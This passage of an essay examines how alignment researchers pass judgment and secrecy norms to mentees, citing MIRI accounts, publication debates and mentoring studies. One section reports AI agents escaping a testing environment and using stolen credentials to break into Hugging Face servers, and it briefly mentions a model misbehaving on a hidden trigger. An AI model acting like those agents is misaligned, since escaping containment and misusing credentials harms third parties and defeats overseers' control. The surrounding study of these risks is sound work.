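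MIRI also made exceptions. Evan Hubinger wrote in *What I'll be doing at MIRI* that he and MIRI had agreed to exempt his research agenda. A commenter on the post took the policy to mean that researchers could publish without any bureaucracy if everyone on a project thought the work should obviously be public. The commenter also warned that people in machine learning may be too quick to decide something is obviously safe because they have so many incentives to publish.

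Two teams could have followed the same policy and published very different amounts, because much depended on what seemed obvious to the people involved. A mentee whose mentor had an exemption like Hubinger's also might not have learned secrecy.

### Jessica Taylor's account and the replies

Jessica Taylor (2021) describes much stricter secrecy in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. CFAR, the Center for Applied Rationality, was a nonprofit closely connected to MIRI. Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before Soares announced the policy, so her account doesn't show how MIRI applied it.

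Taylor recalls that MIRI became very secretive as its leaders came to expect advanced AI sooner. Many of her colleagues worked on secret projects about which she learned almost nothing. She says she and other researchers were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because the question might force someone to reveal that they were on a secret project. They were supposed to discuss their work with an executive instead, who could put people with similar projects in touch.

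She also wanted to write a blog post estimating when advanced AI would arrive. She says people discouraged her, arguing that a real conversation about the question would make AI come sooner. She adds that the restrictions were hard to discuss because people who can't speak freely about an institution can't easily complain about its limits on speech.

This is one person's recollection, published about four years after she left, and people who were there dispute parts of it. Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that he felt misunderstood or misconstrued in a few places and remembered regular miscommunication between them. His main example concerned a plan for using advanced AI safely, so his reply doesn't settle whether MIRI had a rule against asking about projects. Taylor thanked him and linked to his reply from her post.

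Other commenters argued about whether such a rule could make sense. One thought it was nuts to keep secrets among the people who best understood the danger, since they needed to be as productive as possible. Others answered that military and intelligence organisations routinely tell people only what they need to know, which limits the damage when someone makes a mistake.

Taylor replied that this rule protected almost nothing, because it hid only who was working on a secret project, and nobody could work out a new AI technique from that. MIRI could have let people say only that their project was secret. Her objection is convincing if she has described the rule completely, but outsiders cannot check whether it had another purpose.

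One commenter had the impression that many researchers preferred to say little because working out exactly what they were allowed to say was more trouble. Taylor answered that the rule was compulsory. The commenter's explanation may still fit many newcomers elsewhere. A newcomer who isn't sure what she can say will probably say less than she is allowed to. The next newcomer may copy her and follow a stricter rule than anyone intended.

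### Mentees who overestimated a rule

Something like this seems to have happened to a group of junior researchers at MIRI. In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023), a written conversation, Kwa and several teammates describe working there under loose guidance from Soares. The project began in September 2022, and some of the team came from MATS. The team talked to Soares for about four hours a day, one week in every six. They wanted to learn how he thought about alignment, but he withheld most of his detailed ideas because he thought they were too close to insights that would make AI more capable.

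As Kwa understood the arrangement, team members could share their own ideas at their discretion, but needed Soares's approval to share his. This rule was hard to follow because the purpose of the project was to absorb his way of thinking. If he suggested an unusual way to look at a problem and a mentee used it to discover something, it wasn't clear whose idea the discovery was. To share it, the team would first have needed a long conversation about which ideas it came from. Kwa says this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything.

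Soares remembered the arrangement differently. In the comments on *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, he wrote that he had made the agreement with one team member, Vivek Hebbar, and that the others owed confidentiality to Hebbar and Hebbar's judgment. He said he had tried to explain this to everyone, perhaps unsuccessfully. Kwa also qualified the original account, adding that Soares had demanded secrecy in only a couple of cases, but the team had preferred to ask him. So for up to a year, some of the mentees may have followed a stricter rule than their mentor thought he had set.

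Kwa came to believe that the team had been too cautious. They had feared that Soares's way of thinking would spread through the alignment community to OpenAI and speed up its work. Looking back, Kwa saw a 15 per cent chance that it would be useful to OpenAI in this way. If it was, Kwa put the chance of its spreading at 15 per cent if the team was careful, and 50 per cent if they talked to lots of people but didn't publish. Talking freely would therefore have raised the overall risk from about 2 per cent to 7.5 per cent.

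When Kwa earlier had more confidence in some of the methods, the first figure would have been 45 per cent instead of 15, and talking freely would have added about 16 points. Kwa stresses that all these numbers are very rough, but they show how admiration can make a mentee secretive, because the more powerful she thinks her mentor's ideas are, the more dangerous it seems to share them.

Secrecy also delayed criticism. When the team eventually talked to Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if they had talked earlier.

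Kwa's teammates were less critical. Jeremy Gillen found the secrecy rules basically reasonable and reported learning more in six months than at any other time. Peter Barnett was disappointed by the results, but came away with a picture of the alignment problem that Barnett doubted anyone could get from MIRI's public writing alone. These accounts suggest that Soares passed on something that wasn't in print, but they can't show whether it was correct. By the team's own account, it hadn't yet led to much progress.

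### MIRI's turn to the public

By the time Kwa's project ended, MIRI was changing its approach. In December 2020, Soares had written that the research effort behind the 2018 policy had largely failed. In 2023, MIRI decided to prioritize policy and public communication over research. Its leaders had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, while the public and policymakers had responded to their warnings better than they expected. Soares and Yudkowsky's book followed in 2025. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser*, MIRI described the book and its publicity as something it had never tried before.

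The change is clearest on timelines for artificial general intelligence, which Taylor had wanted to write about. In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when it would arrive and published the results. The median answer was 9 years and the mean was 14.6.

But MIRI had become more open about the danger of AI, not necessarily about technical ideas that might add to it. Kwa's team was still keeping Soares's ideas private in the year MIRI decided to speak up. Someone who worked at MIRI in 2017 might also have moved elsewhere and taught mentees to avoid discussing timelines, years after MIRI began discussing them in public. A mentee who knows the original reason for a habit can more easily notice when that reason no longer applies.

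### The case for publishing

Researchers outside MIRI were having a similar argument about interpretability. In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan discussed the worry that understanding neural networks would help people improve them. The worry had some basis. Researchers at Anthropic had described "induction heads", parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that the word that came after it will come next again. The designers of H3, a new kind of language model, then used a test based on induction heads to find what similar designs couldn't do.

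Publication has large benefits for safety too. Other researchers can check a result and build on it, newcomers can learn from it, and safety teams at every company can use it. Hobbhahn and Chan concluded that no single publication policy fits all interpretability research. They recommended publishing work widely when it has low potential to advance capabilities, and showing it to a few trusted people first when that potential is high.

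This is a sensible compromise, but someone still has to sort the results into the two groups. The author usually understands a result best but also has the most to gain from publishing it. The H3 example doesn't make the sorting much easier, because it shows that interpretability research can help people build new models, but not how long they would have taken to find the same weakness without it.

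Mentors can avoid much of the problem by giving fellows projects that contain nothing confidential. In a 2025 advertisement for its fellowship, Anthropic said fellows would mainly use outside resources, such as open models, and would aim to produce something public, such as a paper. A fellow in such a programme could reasonably conclude that research normally ends in publication.

A fellow whose mentor works at an AI company may never see him decide what to withhold about the company's own models. If the company later hires her, she will have to make such decisions with little practice, and mistakes can have worse consequences for her than they would have had in the fellowship.

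### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the firings on 2 October, and OpenAI publicly defended the dismissals a week later. ABC News carried an Associated Press story, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), that reported both sides.

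The dispute is partly about METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In July, OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR released a detailed report in late August.

OpenAI said its own investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It didn't give a more specific reason.

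Korbak says OpenAI cited the way he had communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal, but gave no further details. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals will discourage employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

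The public evidence isn't enough to decide between these accounts, and both could be partly true. Someone can share information for the sake of safety, remove what seems sensitive, and still break a rule. If OpenAI's policies were as clear as it says, the three researchers either misread them or knowingly broke them. If the policies left room for judgment, the researchers may have done something they considered normal and OpenAI considered a serious breach.

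A junior researcher at OpenAI could draw several conclusions from this. She might decide never to speak to an outside evaluator, or to do so only with written permission for each document. She might think that the three were careless, or that the company punishes people who take safety seriously. All of these conclusions fit the public facts. Her team lead may know more but be unable to tell her, so she will probably watch what the lead does. If the lead cancels a call with METR the following week, she can't tell whether the lead was told to cancel, was afraid or was just busy.

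She also has a strong reason to say too little. She could lose her job for sharing something she shouldn't, but probably nobody will notice if she withholds something that METR needed. Employees in her position may therefore become more secretive than the written policy requires, even if OpenAI wants them to help outside evaluators.

### Do students share their supervisors' openness?

Some evidence suggests that students resemble their supervisors in how openly they publish, but it comes from biomedicine. Haven, Abunijela and Hildebrand (2023), in *Biomedical supervisors' role modeling of open science practices*, studied 211 pairs of doctoral candidates and supervisors at four Dutch university medical centres. They collected 2,062 publications and checked whether each was open access (free to read) and whether its authors had shared the data. They excluded supervisors' papers that the candidate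 had co-written, so the same paper couldn't count for both.

They reported the results as odds ratios, where a ratio of 1 would mean that the supervisor's habits made no difference.

| What the candidate did | Compared with candidates whose supervisor | Odds ratio | Adjusted for institution (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published open access | did so no more than the national average of 76% | 1.99 | 1.64 (0.94–2.85) |
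| Shared data, according to software | never shared data | 2.09 | 2.21 (1.19–4.12) |
| Shared data, checked by hand | never shared data | 3.74 | 4.60 (1.86–11.35) |

The result for open access could be due to chance once the institution is taken into account, since the interval includes 1. Because of Dutch universities and funders, 83 per cent of all the papers were open access, which left supervisors little room to make a difference.

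The link was stronger for sharing data, which was much rarer. If candidates whose supervisors never share data shared it in 3 per cent of their own papers, an odds ratio of 4.6 would mean that the other candidates did so in about 12 per cent. But the confidence interval is wide, corresponding to anything from about 5 to 26 per cent, because only 34 of the candidates' papers had shared data that the researchers could verify.

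Haven and colleagues say their study can't show that supervisors caused the difference. Geneticists, for example, may find it easier to share data than clinical researchers, who have to protect patients' privacy. A student who chooses genetics may get both a supervisor who shares data and data that are easy to share. Similarly, young scientists who chose to work on drugs tended to get advisers with patents.

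Doctoral candidates lead many of the campaigns for open science, so they may also influence their supervisors. Haven and colleagues looked only at papers from the candidates' theses, so they don't know who was already sharing data before the doctorate.

Even a proven effect would apply only loosely to alignment. A biomedical student who copies her supervisor's openness learns a practice most of her field approves of, at least in principle. An alignment mentee has to learn when openness is a mistake, which researchers disagree about.

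### How secrecy increases dependence on mentors

The less a group writes down, the more a newcomer depends on people who can tell her the rest. Suppose a group has 20 useful ideas, each of which takes two hours to explain in person. A mentee meets her mentor for an hour a week over 12 weeks, which is enough time for six ideas. If the group has published 15, she can read those and her mentor can explain the other five. If it has published only five, he can explain six of the remaining 15, and she finishes knowing 11 of the 20.

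| Ideas the group has published | What someone without a mentor can learn | What the mentee can learn | Share she gets from her mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 of 20 | 15 | 20 | 25% |
| 5 of 20 | 5 | 11 | 55% |

When less is published, a mentee learns less in total, but more than half of what she learns comes from her mentor. He also chooses which six ideas she hears. A researcher without a mentor learns even less, so a place with one becomes more valuable. However, an applicant can't read the unpublished work that would help her decide which mentor to choose.

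Secrecy can reinforce itself. When fewer outsiders know enough about a group's ideas to criticise them, the group's mistakes last longer. One such mistake may be to overestimate how dangerous the ideas are, which gives the group a reason to keep publishing little. Kwa became less worried about sharing most of the team's work only after a year without impressive results.

*A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes an attractive solution, a central organisation where the best researchers share everything with one another and nothing with outsiders. Its author thinks MIRI hasn't lived up to its potential in that role. Such an organisation would make its members less dependent on a single mentor, but getting in would matter more for everyone else. If Taylor remembers correctly, colleagues in an organisation closed to outsiders can also end up keeping secrets from one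 another.

A mentee's hardest task is to judge whether her mentor is right to be so secretive. She can compare his taste in problems with other people's published work, and his p(doom) with other people's estimates. But to judge his decisions to withhold results, she would need to know what other researchers withheld and what happened afterwards, which they have usually kept private too. In a three-month fellowship, she may see only two or three such decisions, all made by him.

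## Writing judgment down and keeping one's own

A mentee depends less on her mentor when more of what he knows is in writing. Most advice about choosing and running a project is safe to publish, and some alignment researchers have tried to write theirs down.

### Olah's exercises

In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), Chris Olah suggests five ways to get round the slow feedback that Nanda describes. Each is less reliable than carrying out an idea, but much faster:

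1. Write a list of research ideas and ask a mentor you respect to rate each from 1 to 10. After some reflection, discuss the ones you disagree about.
2. When other people try an idea you had, compare their results with what you expected.
3. Interview researchers about how they pick problems and what they are ultimately trying to do.
4. Read the history of science, and consider why some people worked on important problems that their contemporaries ignored.
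5. Ask where your own taste and your community's have been wrong in recent years. Find a neighbouring school with different taste and state the strongest version of its view.

In an invented example of the first exercise, a mentee rates five ideas before showing the list to her mentor. Olah doesn't spell out that the mentee should rate them first, but if she doesn't, she may not notice that she disagrees with her mentor.

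| Idea | Her rating | His rating |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a published result on deception holds in three other models | 4 | 8 |
| Train a model to explain why it refuses requests | 8 | 3 |
| Measure how often a model's written reasoning mentions a hint it used | 7 | 7 |
| Test whether longer reasoning is harder to monitor | 6 | 5 |
| Build a public collection of model failures | 5 | 4 |

She thinks about the first two for a day before they meet. He tells her that two groups are building on the deception result, and that one of them can't reproduce it. She couldn't have known this, and she raises her rating to 8. He dislikes the second idea because, he says, a former fellow tried it and the model's explanations were made up. She asks how the fellow knew, and he realises that nobody checked. She lowers her rating to 6 and he raises his to 5.

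They skip the third idea because they both gave it a 7. But she likes it because it is easy to measure, and he likes it because companies rely on reading models' reasoning to catch bad behaviour. They will probably disagree about the next idea that has only one of these advantages, so it would be worth also discussing one or two ideas they scored the same.

She could predict his answers by imitating him, but she can't do well at this exercise that way. His rating is still only an opinion. *rTaste* (2026) describes research in which experts rated language models' ideas as more novel than people's, but the models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out. Olah's second exercise helps here, because if she keeps her list and another group tries the refusal idea next year, she can check both their ratings against the result.

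Someone without a mentor can do the second, fourth and fifth exercises alone, and the third with anyone willing to talk. But Olah doesn't include any rated ideas, so a reader learns how to get feedback but not what Olah's feedback would have been. Olah thinks the exercises helped, personally and with the occasional mentee, but calls the list a rough note and doesn't report testing it.

Two researchers who replied to Olah thought mentors were part of the problem. Christian Szegedy said that most of his research mistakes came from listening to criticism from mentors he respected. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since we seldom hear from people who ignored their mentors and failed. Sergey Gorbunov advised junior researchers not to listen to established ones at all, and admitted that this advice could be self-defeating.

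### Perez's criteria

Ethan Perez, who runs experiments on language models, wrote *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* partly to tell collaborators what he looks for. He gives 70 per cent of the weight to getting ideas to work quickly, including 45 per cent for implementation speed. Setting the project's direction gets 20 per cent, clear communication 5 per cent, and everything else, such as being a good teammate, 5 per cent. With beginners he puts even more weight on carrying out experiments, because he often sets the direction himself.

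A mentee would otherwise have to guess these priorities from his reactions. If he praised her week's work, she might think she had chosen a deep question, when he was actually pleased that she had run 12 experiments.

Perez also recommends an order in which to try methods, starting with sending 10 to 100 messages to a model in an ordinary chat window. If that isn't enough, she can add examples to the prompt, then generate several answers and keep the best, then fine-tune the model. Reinforcement learning is generally a last resort because it is slow and complicated. He recommends keeping experiments under about 16 hours, so she can run one overnight and plan the next in the morning. Whenever she presents a result, she should also propose what to do next, which gives her collaborators a chance to correct her judgment.

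A reader with no mentor can use much of this immediately, and Perez thinks most people could meet the criteria fairly well after 6 to 18 months of trying. But he says to skip a step only with "a very strong reason", and a beginner can't easily tell whether a reason is that strong. Polanyi makes the same point about maxims, which he says help only people who already have some of the skill. Perez also leaves out interpretability and, deliberately, the choice of project.

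He discusses that choice in an interview, *How I select alignment research projects*. The interviewer, Henry Sleight, suggested that quick experiments might work for Perez because he has good intuitions about alignment, and so might not work for others. Perez thought this was fair, but said he didn't have particularly strong intuitions. He knows roughly which areas people consider relevant, and is less opinionated about them than others are. He may be underestimating himself, since experts often don't notice what they are doing. If he is right, someone who copies his method will still get her sense of what matters from the people around her.

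### What people can settle by talking

One study gives a rough idea of how much of a researcher's judgment can be put into words. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten safety researchers to rate 135 research proposals that an AI model had written. Four people rated each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and used another AI model to classify the main cause of 129 disagreements:

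| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as whether a technique will work more widely | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One person misread the proposal | 17% |
| One person didn't know about earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Uncertainty about whether the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

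About a quarter of the disagreements come from a misreading or from not knowing about an earlier paper, which a minute's conversation can clear up. The causes in the top two rows, which account for 44 per cent, are closer to research taste. People can often explain these differences too, but doing so may not change anyone's mind. In one discussion, one of two researchers preferred a proposal because it was a simple first step, while the other thought it lacked novelty. They understood each other's reasons but kept their rankings.

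A mentor who writes down all his reasons may make his taste clear without passing it on. His mentee still has to decide whether to weigh novelty as he does, and a second mentor who weighs it differently can help her with that.

### One mentor or two

There is some evidence from biomedicine that a second mentor helps. Liénard and colleagues studied 12,853 trainees, who made up 18,856 combinations of trainee, graduate mentor and postdoctoral mentor because some had several mentors of one kind. They summarised the vocabulary of each person's abstracts as a list of 400 numbers and measured how similar two people's lists were, excluding papers the two had written together. They counted a trainee as successful if she went on to train at least one graduate student or postdoctoral researcher, which about 40 per cent did.

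Compared with other trainees, successful ones did work more like that of each of their two mentors, whose own work was less alike. Liénard and colleagues call this intellectual synthesis. The similarity between the two mentors contributed only about a fifth as much to the statistical model's accuracy as the number of people the postdoctoral mentor trained per decade. For each extra person trained per decade, a trainee's odds of success were 8.9 per cent higher.

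There is also stronger evidence for having two dissimilar mentors than for combining their work. With the other factors included in the model, a trainee's resemblance to her graduate mentor no longer improved its predictions.

The study is observational. Someone confident enough to change fields might have succeeded anyway, and two mentors in different fields can introduce a trainee to more people. Neuroscience accounted for 62 per cent of the combinations, and only 2,109 combinations had complete enough records for the final model.

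*Advisor–Advisee Research Overlap and Its Implications for Scientists' Early-Career Performance* seems to point the other way. Ding, Liu and colleagues studied 11,289 American biomedical scientists who trained between 1985 and 2009 and became faculty members. Those whose research overlapped more with their adviser's won more major grants and published more highly cited papers in their first ten years. Overlap didn't seem to make their work less disruptive. After comparing fields of different maturity and advisers of different status, Ding and colleagues concluded that the main cause of this advantage was probably tacit knowledge rather than the adviser's prestige.

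Both studies can be right, since a trainee can stay close to two mentors who differ from each other. The best distance may also depend on career stage, as overlap with a mentor could help someone win a first grant but hold her back 15 years later. *Exaptation* (2024) found that academic mentees had the most long-term impact if they moved a moderate distance from their mentor's topics, and the students of future prizewinners also did best when they worked on their own topics.

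Academic success is a poor measure of judgment about AI risk. An alignment researcher who joined a company and never trained anyone would have failed by Liénard and colleagues' definition. Grants and citations depend on the opinions of others in the field, who may share the adviser's mistakes. In biomedicine, someone will eventually find out that a drug doesn't work, but a mentee who adopts a mistaken view of how an AI catastrophe might happen could have a long and well-funded career without anything proving her wrong.

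### AI models as judges of research ideas

A mentee can now ask an AI model about an idea at any hour and get an answer within a minute. To test how well models judge ideas, Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident that one proposal was much better than the other. Other researchers agreed with that judgment about 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and none of the others did clearly better than chance. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra, might do better.

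Some of the models' mistakes resemble those of a mentee who learns her mentor's preferences instead of understanding the problem. When Baig and colleagues showed models examples of researchers' past preferences, the models often just checked which techniques a given researcher liked. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. According to *rTaste*, models that judge whether a proposal is sound are strongly biased towards approval, which makes them poor substitutes for a mentor who is willing to reject proposals.

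AI models propose some experiments much more readily than others. *Can Frontier Models Autocomplete Safety Research?* describes a test with four alignment papers. Seven models were given each paper's main finding, without its other experiments, and proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments. Another model checked whether any proposal matched what the researchers had done. Together, the seven models proposed all eight of the missing experiments for one paper, but only two of seven for another.

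The five they missed all involved inoculation prompting, a technique that tells a model to behave badly during training so that it will behave well without the instruction. The visible part of the paper was about a model that misbehaved only when a question mentioned fish or the sea, and the researchers had noticed a connection to inoculation prompting that wasn't obvious. But the models' suggestions were often reasonable, such as asking someone to find the trigger without seeing the training data. A model can therefore get a low score for a good plan that differs from the published one.

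A commenter also pointed out that the test used few papers and small samples, and that it wrongly reported that two models had memorised a paper that came out after their training data ended. The project's organisers accepted the correction. Even if the scores are right, a fellow with ten weeks can't do much with 64 suggestions unless she can tell which three to try.

Two larger studies of AI research more broadly found a similar weakness. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as people, but reached only 18 per cent of the human level at matching specific ideas. Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, tested an AI agent using 152 conference papers. On a scale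 from 0 to 1, it scored 0.29 for its best idea per paper, 0.36 for designing the experiments and 0.65 for writing up the results. Of 20 ideas sampled from the agent, 17 mainly combined parts of the papers it had read, while none of the human ideas did. The agent used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model chosen because it couldn't have seen the papers in training, so current systems may do better.

AI does much better when someone has already chosen the problem and a way to score the answer. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much computing a model needs for its experiments to match the best human expert on a fixed problem. By this measure, the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents looking for ways to make a model less deceptive found a method that beat experienced researchers' ideas.

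AI models show much the same pattern as human beginners, who learn to choose experiments long before they learn to choose problems. A mentee can sensibly ask a model which controls are missing and give less weight to its opinion on whether the project matters. If her friends all ask the same model, she should count their agreement as one opinion, as she would if they shared a mentor.

### If AI does the junior's work

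AI could also change who gets to learn from whom. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2026) models an economy in which people work first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert and acquires that expert's skill. The best experts attract more novices than they can take. Novices would pay for these places, but they have no savings and can't borrow against skills that a lender could neither verify nor seize, so they can offer only their work.

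Suppose there are 120 novices and each expert needs six. The 20 best experts take all of them. AI then takes over a third of the novices' tasks, so each expert needs only four. The 20 best take 80 novices, and the other 40 go to ten weaker experts who previously couldn't afford to hire anyone. If novices reach an average skill of 10 under the best experts and 4 under the others, the next generation's average falls from 10 to 8. Every novice still has a job, and the economy produces more at first, but later growth may be slower.

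The opposite can happen if AI also saves the experts a lot of time. If each expert could run two projects at once, each would need eight novices, and the best 15 experts could train everyone. Ide thinks the early evidence on AI fits the first case better, but there is little direct evidence on which experts young workers learn from.

Alignment mentoring has some of the same features. Perez gives 45 per cent of the weight to fast implementation, and a mentor who can get code from an AI agent overnight has less reason to spend an hour a week with a fellow who writes it. The mentor might take fewer fellows, or choose those who already have good judgment. But the mentor could also use the agents to run more projects and take more fellows. In winter 2024–25, MATS mentors already wanted more fellows than the programme could admit.

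Ide assumes that everyone can see who the best experts are. In alignment they can't, so if fellows spread out over more mentors, the field might lose some skill but also be less exposed to a few people's mistakes. The effect on mentees also depends on which tasks AI takes over. A mentee loses little if an agent sets up her server, but if it reads all her transcripts and sends her a summary, she misses the examples that would have developed her intuition.

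### Three practices for a mentor and mentee

Before a mentee asks her mentor what he thinks of an idea, or how likely he thinks a catastrophe is, she can write down her own answer and a one-sentence reason for it. Once she has heard him say 40 per cent, she can't find out what she would have said without him. If she later changes her mind, she should keep the first answer next to the new one. A mentor can do the same, because a persuasive mentee may influence him too.

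The closest test of this is Baig and colleagues' study, in which everyone rated proposals alone before discussing them in pairs. When researchers were strongly confident, they agreed with people outside their pair 59 per cent of the time before the discussion and 68 per cent afterwards. Averaging the two partners' first scores gave only 57 per cent, so the discussion itself may have helped. Across all confidence levels, though, agreement fell from 53 to 49 per cent. The 68 per cent is based on about 60 comparisons, half of them from one researcher, so the increase could easily be due to chance. Because nobody skipped the private rating, the study can't show whether it made a difference.

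A mentee can also note where a belief came from. She might write, "Interpretability won't work on larger models. From my mentor, who heard it in a talk. Not checked." This helps her avoid counting one person's opinion several times. She can also see which of her beliefs to reconsider if that person changes his mind, as Nanda did about the most ambitious form of interpretability. She should make the note straight away, before she forgets the source. This practice seems untested. The 2022 survey about AI timelines showed that people can name whom they defer to, but not that naming them improves their judgment.

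The third practice is to work under a second mentor who disagrees with the first. A mentee who had only Daniel, for example, might never hear Victor's objections to her experiment. Liénard and colleagues provide the closest evidence, but they measured whether mentors worked on different subjects, and two neuroscientists can study different parts of the brain and still agree about what makes a good experiment.

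Trying to please both mentors at once could make her work worse. Olah warns that students who adjust their interests to suit an adviser tend to produce ideas "optimized for compromise rather than quality". The trainees in Liénard and colleagues' study mostly had their two mentors one after the other, which avoids some of this problem. If a second fellowship isn't possible, she can ask her mentor to name someone he respects who thinks he is wrong, and ask that person to talk with her for an hour.

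She shouldn't expect the second mentor to settle the matter, since the two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate understood each other's arguments and still disagreed.
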